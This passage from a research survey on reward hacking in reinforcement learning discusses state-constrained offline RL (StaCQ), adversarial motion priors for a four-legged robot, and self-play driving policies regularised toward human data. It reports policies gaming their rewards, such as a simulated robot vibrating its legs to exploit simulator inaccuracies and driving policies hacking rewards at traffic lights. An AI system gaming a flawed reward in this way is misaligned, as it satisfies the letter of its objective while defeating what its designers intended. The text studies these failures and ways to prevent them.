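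Other methods act on states directly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) describes a method that steers a policy back when it drifts into unfamiliar states. The policy visited almost only states covered by the data, and this correction alone stopped the overestimation of unfamiliar actions. The policy also avoided recorded states with low estimated value. This helps when the reward is right, but a wrong reward could steer the policy away from good states.

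*State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) drops the limit to recorded actions. Its agent may take any action that leads to a recorded state. The paper illustrates the benefit with a 10-by-10 maze and four recorded runs. An agent limited to recorded state-action pairs reaches the goal from only 11 of the 57 recorded cells, because it cannot step from one run to a neighbouring one. An agent limited only to recorded states reaches the goal from all 57.

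In a maze, it is obvious which cells are next to each other. For robots, their algorithm, StaCQ, has to learn this from the data in several steps:

1. It trains a forward model $f(s,a)$, which predicts the next state, and an inverse model $I(s,s')$, which predicts the action that leads from $s$ to $s'$.
2. It counts a recorded state $\hat s'$ as reachable from $s$ if the predicted action would lead there, that is, if $f(s, I(s,\hat s'))$ is within a small distance of $\hat s'$.
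3. It estimates the value $Q(s,\hat s')$ of moving from $s$ to each reachable recorded state.
4. It trains the policy to maximise

$$\lambda\,Q\big(s,f(s,\pi(s))\big)-\big\|f(s,\pi(s))-\hat s'_{\text{best}}\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat s'_{\text{best}}$ is the reachable recorded state with the highest value. The penalty compares where the policy ends up with where it should end up, and does not compare actions.

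Hepburn and colleagues compared StaCQ with three methods that keep to recorded state-action pairs. The table gives average scores on running tasks, excluding recordings of random movement, and on mazes that a four-legged robot must cross.

| Method | Nine running data sets | Six maze data sets |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 66.9 | 19.0 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| StaCQ | 90.4 | 51.6 |

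StaCQ scores clearly higher on the running tasks but lower than IQL in the mazes, where StaCQ's scores varied widely between runs. Hepburn and colleagues attribute IQL's lead to how it turns estimated values into a policy. Some of StaCQ's advantage on the running tasks may come from its learned models rather than the looser limit. RAMBO, which also learns a model of the environment, averaged 83.7 on those tasks.

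They also prove that, in a deterministic environment, limiting states never gives a policy that earns less training reward than limiting state-action pairs. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the extra freedom in choosing actions could equally help the policy hack it.

StaCQ also ignores how often a state appears in the data. In the three-state traffic example, human drivers block the ramp 2% of the time, so the data include that state and StaCQ would let a policy block the ramp permanently. A chi-squared occupancy penalty would discourage this because the density ratio would be 50. The benchmark results are evidence for comparing states instead of actions, but they do not show that restricting a policy to states in the data is enough to prevent reward hacking.

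### Robots that move like dogs

In one robotics case, a simple reward went wrong, and limiting the states the policy visited helped on a physical four-legged robot. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used a method from computer animation. Peng and colleagues had introduced adversarial motion priors in 2021 to make simulated characters move naturally while performing a task.

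The robot's task reward was for matching a commanded speed and rate of turn. The reference was 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, adapted to the robot's body. A discriminator saw pairs of successive states and learned to output 1 for the dog's movements and −1 for the robot's. The robot then received a style reward of

$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14\,(D-1)^2\big],$$

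where $D$ is the discriminator's output. The total reward gave the style a weight of 0.65 and the task a weight of 0.35. Actions do not enter the comparison at all. This suits the problem, since a recording of a dog contains no motor commands.

Without the style reward, the simulated robot learned to move by vibrating its legs against the ground at high speed, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. Escontrela and colleagues also compared the versions with and without the style reward to a hand-designed reward that had 13 style terms. They measured energy use by the cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed.

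| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed with motion prior | Speed with no style reward | Energy cost with motion prior | Energy cost with hand-designed style | Energy cost with no style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy with no style reward followed the commanded speed most closely, so it did best on the task as written. But it used about 5 to 13 times as much energy as the policy with the motion prior, and its movements were too violent to try on the real robot. The policy with the motion prior was slightly less accurate, moving 0.03 to 0.09 metres per second slower than the commanded speed.

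On the physical robot, the policy with the motion prior followed changing commands and steered through a course with sharp turns, although the recordings did not include the dog moving at the commanded speeds. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the robot switched from a pace to a canter. A limit on movement can therefore allow new behaviour that the task requires.

This is close to reward hacking, because the task reward left out energy use and suitability for real hardware. It does not fully meet the earlier definition, because the dog is not a policy running on the robot and has no true return to compare with. The problem also came partly from the simulator. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the result depended partly on the data, since dogs already move efficiently. A robot trained on recordings of a wasteful gait would presumably have learned to waste energy.

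The style reward is also a much weaker deterrent than the chi-squared penalty in Theorem 5.1. Let $u$ be the policy's density for a movement divided by the dog's. If we ignore a term that stabilises training, the best discriminator outputs $(1-u)/(1+u)$, and substituting this into the formula gives a style reward of $1-\big(u/(1+u)\big)^2$.

| Density ratio $u$ | Style reward | Loss compared with matching the dog | Chi-squared charge, $u-1$ |
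|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 999 |

Even a very strange movement loses at most 0.75 in style reward per step compared with matching the dog, or 0.49 after weighting. The task reward here was also bounded, which kept the two rewards in balance. With an unbounded proxy, a hack could gain more reward than it loses in style.

Researchers still use motion priors for legged robots. *PALo* (2025), a paper on four-legged walking, describes them as a way to avoid hand-written rewards, whose loopholes agents may exploit.

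### Driving like people

Recent work on automated driving often uses self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a simulator and learns from their encounters. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained such policies on the map of a real city, without a penalty for departing from human driving. The policies performed worse than an earlier self-play system on two benchmarks. The researchers traced the gap to failures including reward hacking at traffic lights and a reward that gave cars no reason to stop at stop signs.

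Other researchers add a penalty for driving unlike people. In *SPACeR* (2025), the training objective subtracts a KL divergence between the policy's action choices and those of a model trained on human driving. The paper adds this penalty because rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions still permit unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) evaluates such policies separately for effectiveness, by counting goals reached, collisions and cars leaving the road, and for realism, by comparing the cars' paths with recorded human ones.

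*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows that a policy can learn to reach its goals without driving like a human. Policies trained with and without a human-data penalty became about equally good at reaching their goals. But without the penalty, the KL divergence from human driving kept rising throughout training, while penalised policies stayed close to human driving.

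These policies still did their task, so their growing distance from human behaviour does not prove reward hacking. But designers want more than cars that reach their goals among copies of themselves, since self-taught cars could settle on habits that work with each other and fail with human drivers. The paper therefore also compares how often a policy causes collisions in self-play and among cars that replay recorded human drives. This comparison is closer to a hidden true reward than realism is, because human-like driving can still be bad driving.

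The penalties in these two papers apply to actions, so they could miss small differences that add up over a journey. They may still suit failures such as running a red light, where the car does something unusual at a particular moment. Retraining Sisask and colleagues' policies, once with a human-data penalty on actions and once with one on visited states, would test both penalties on a hack that the researchers did not plant.
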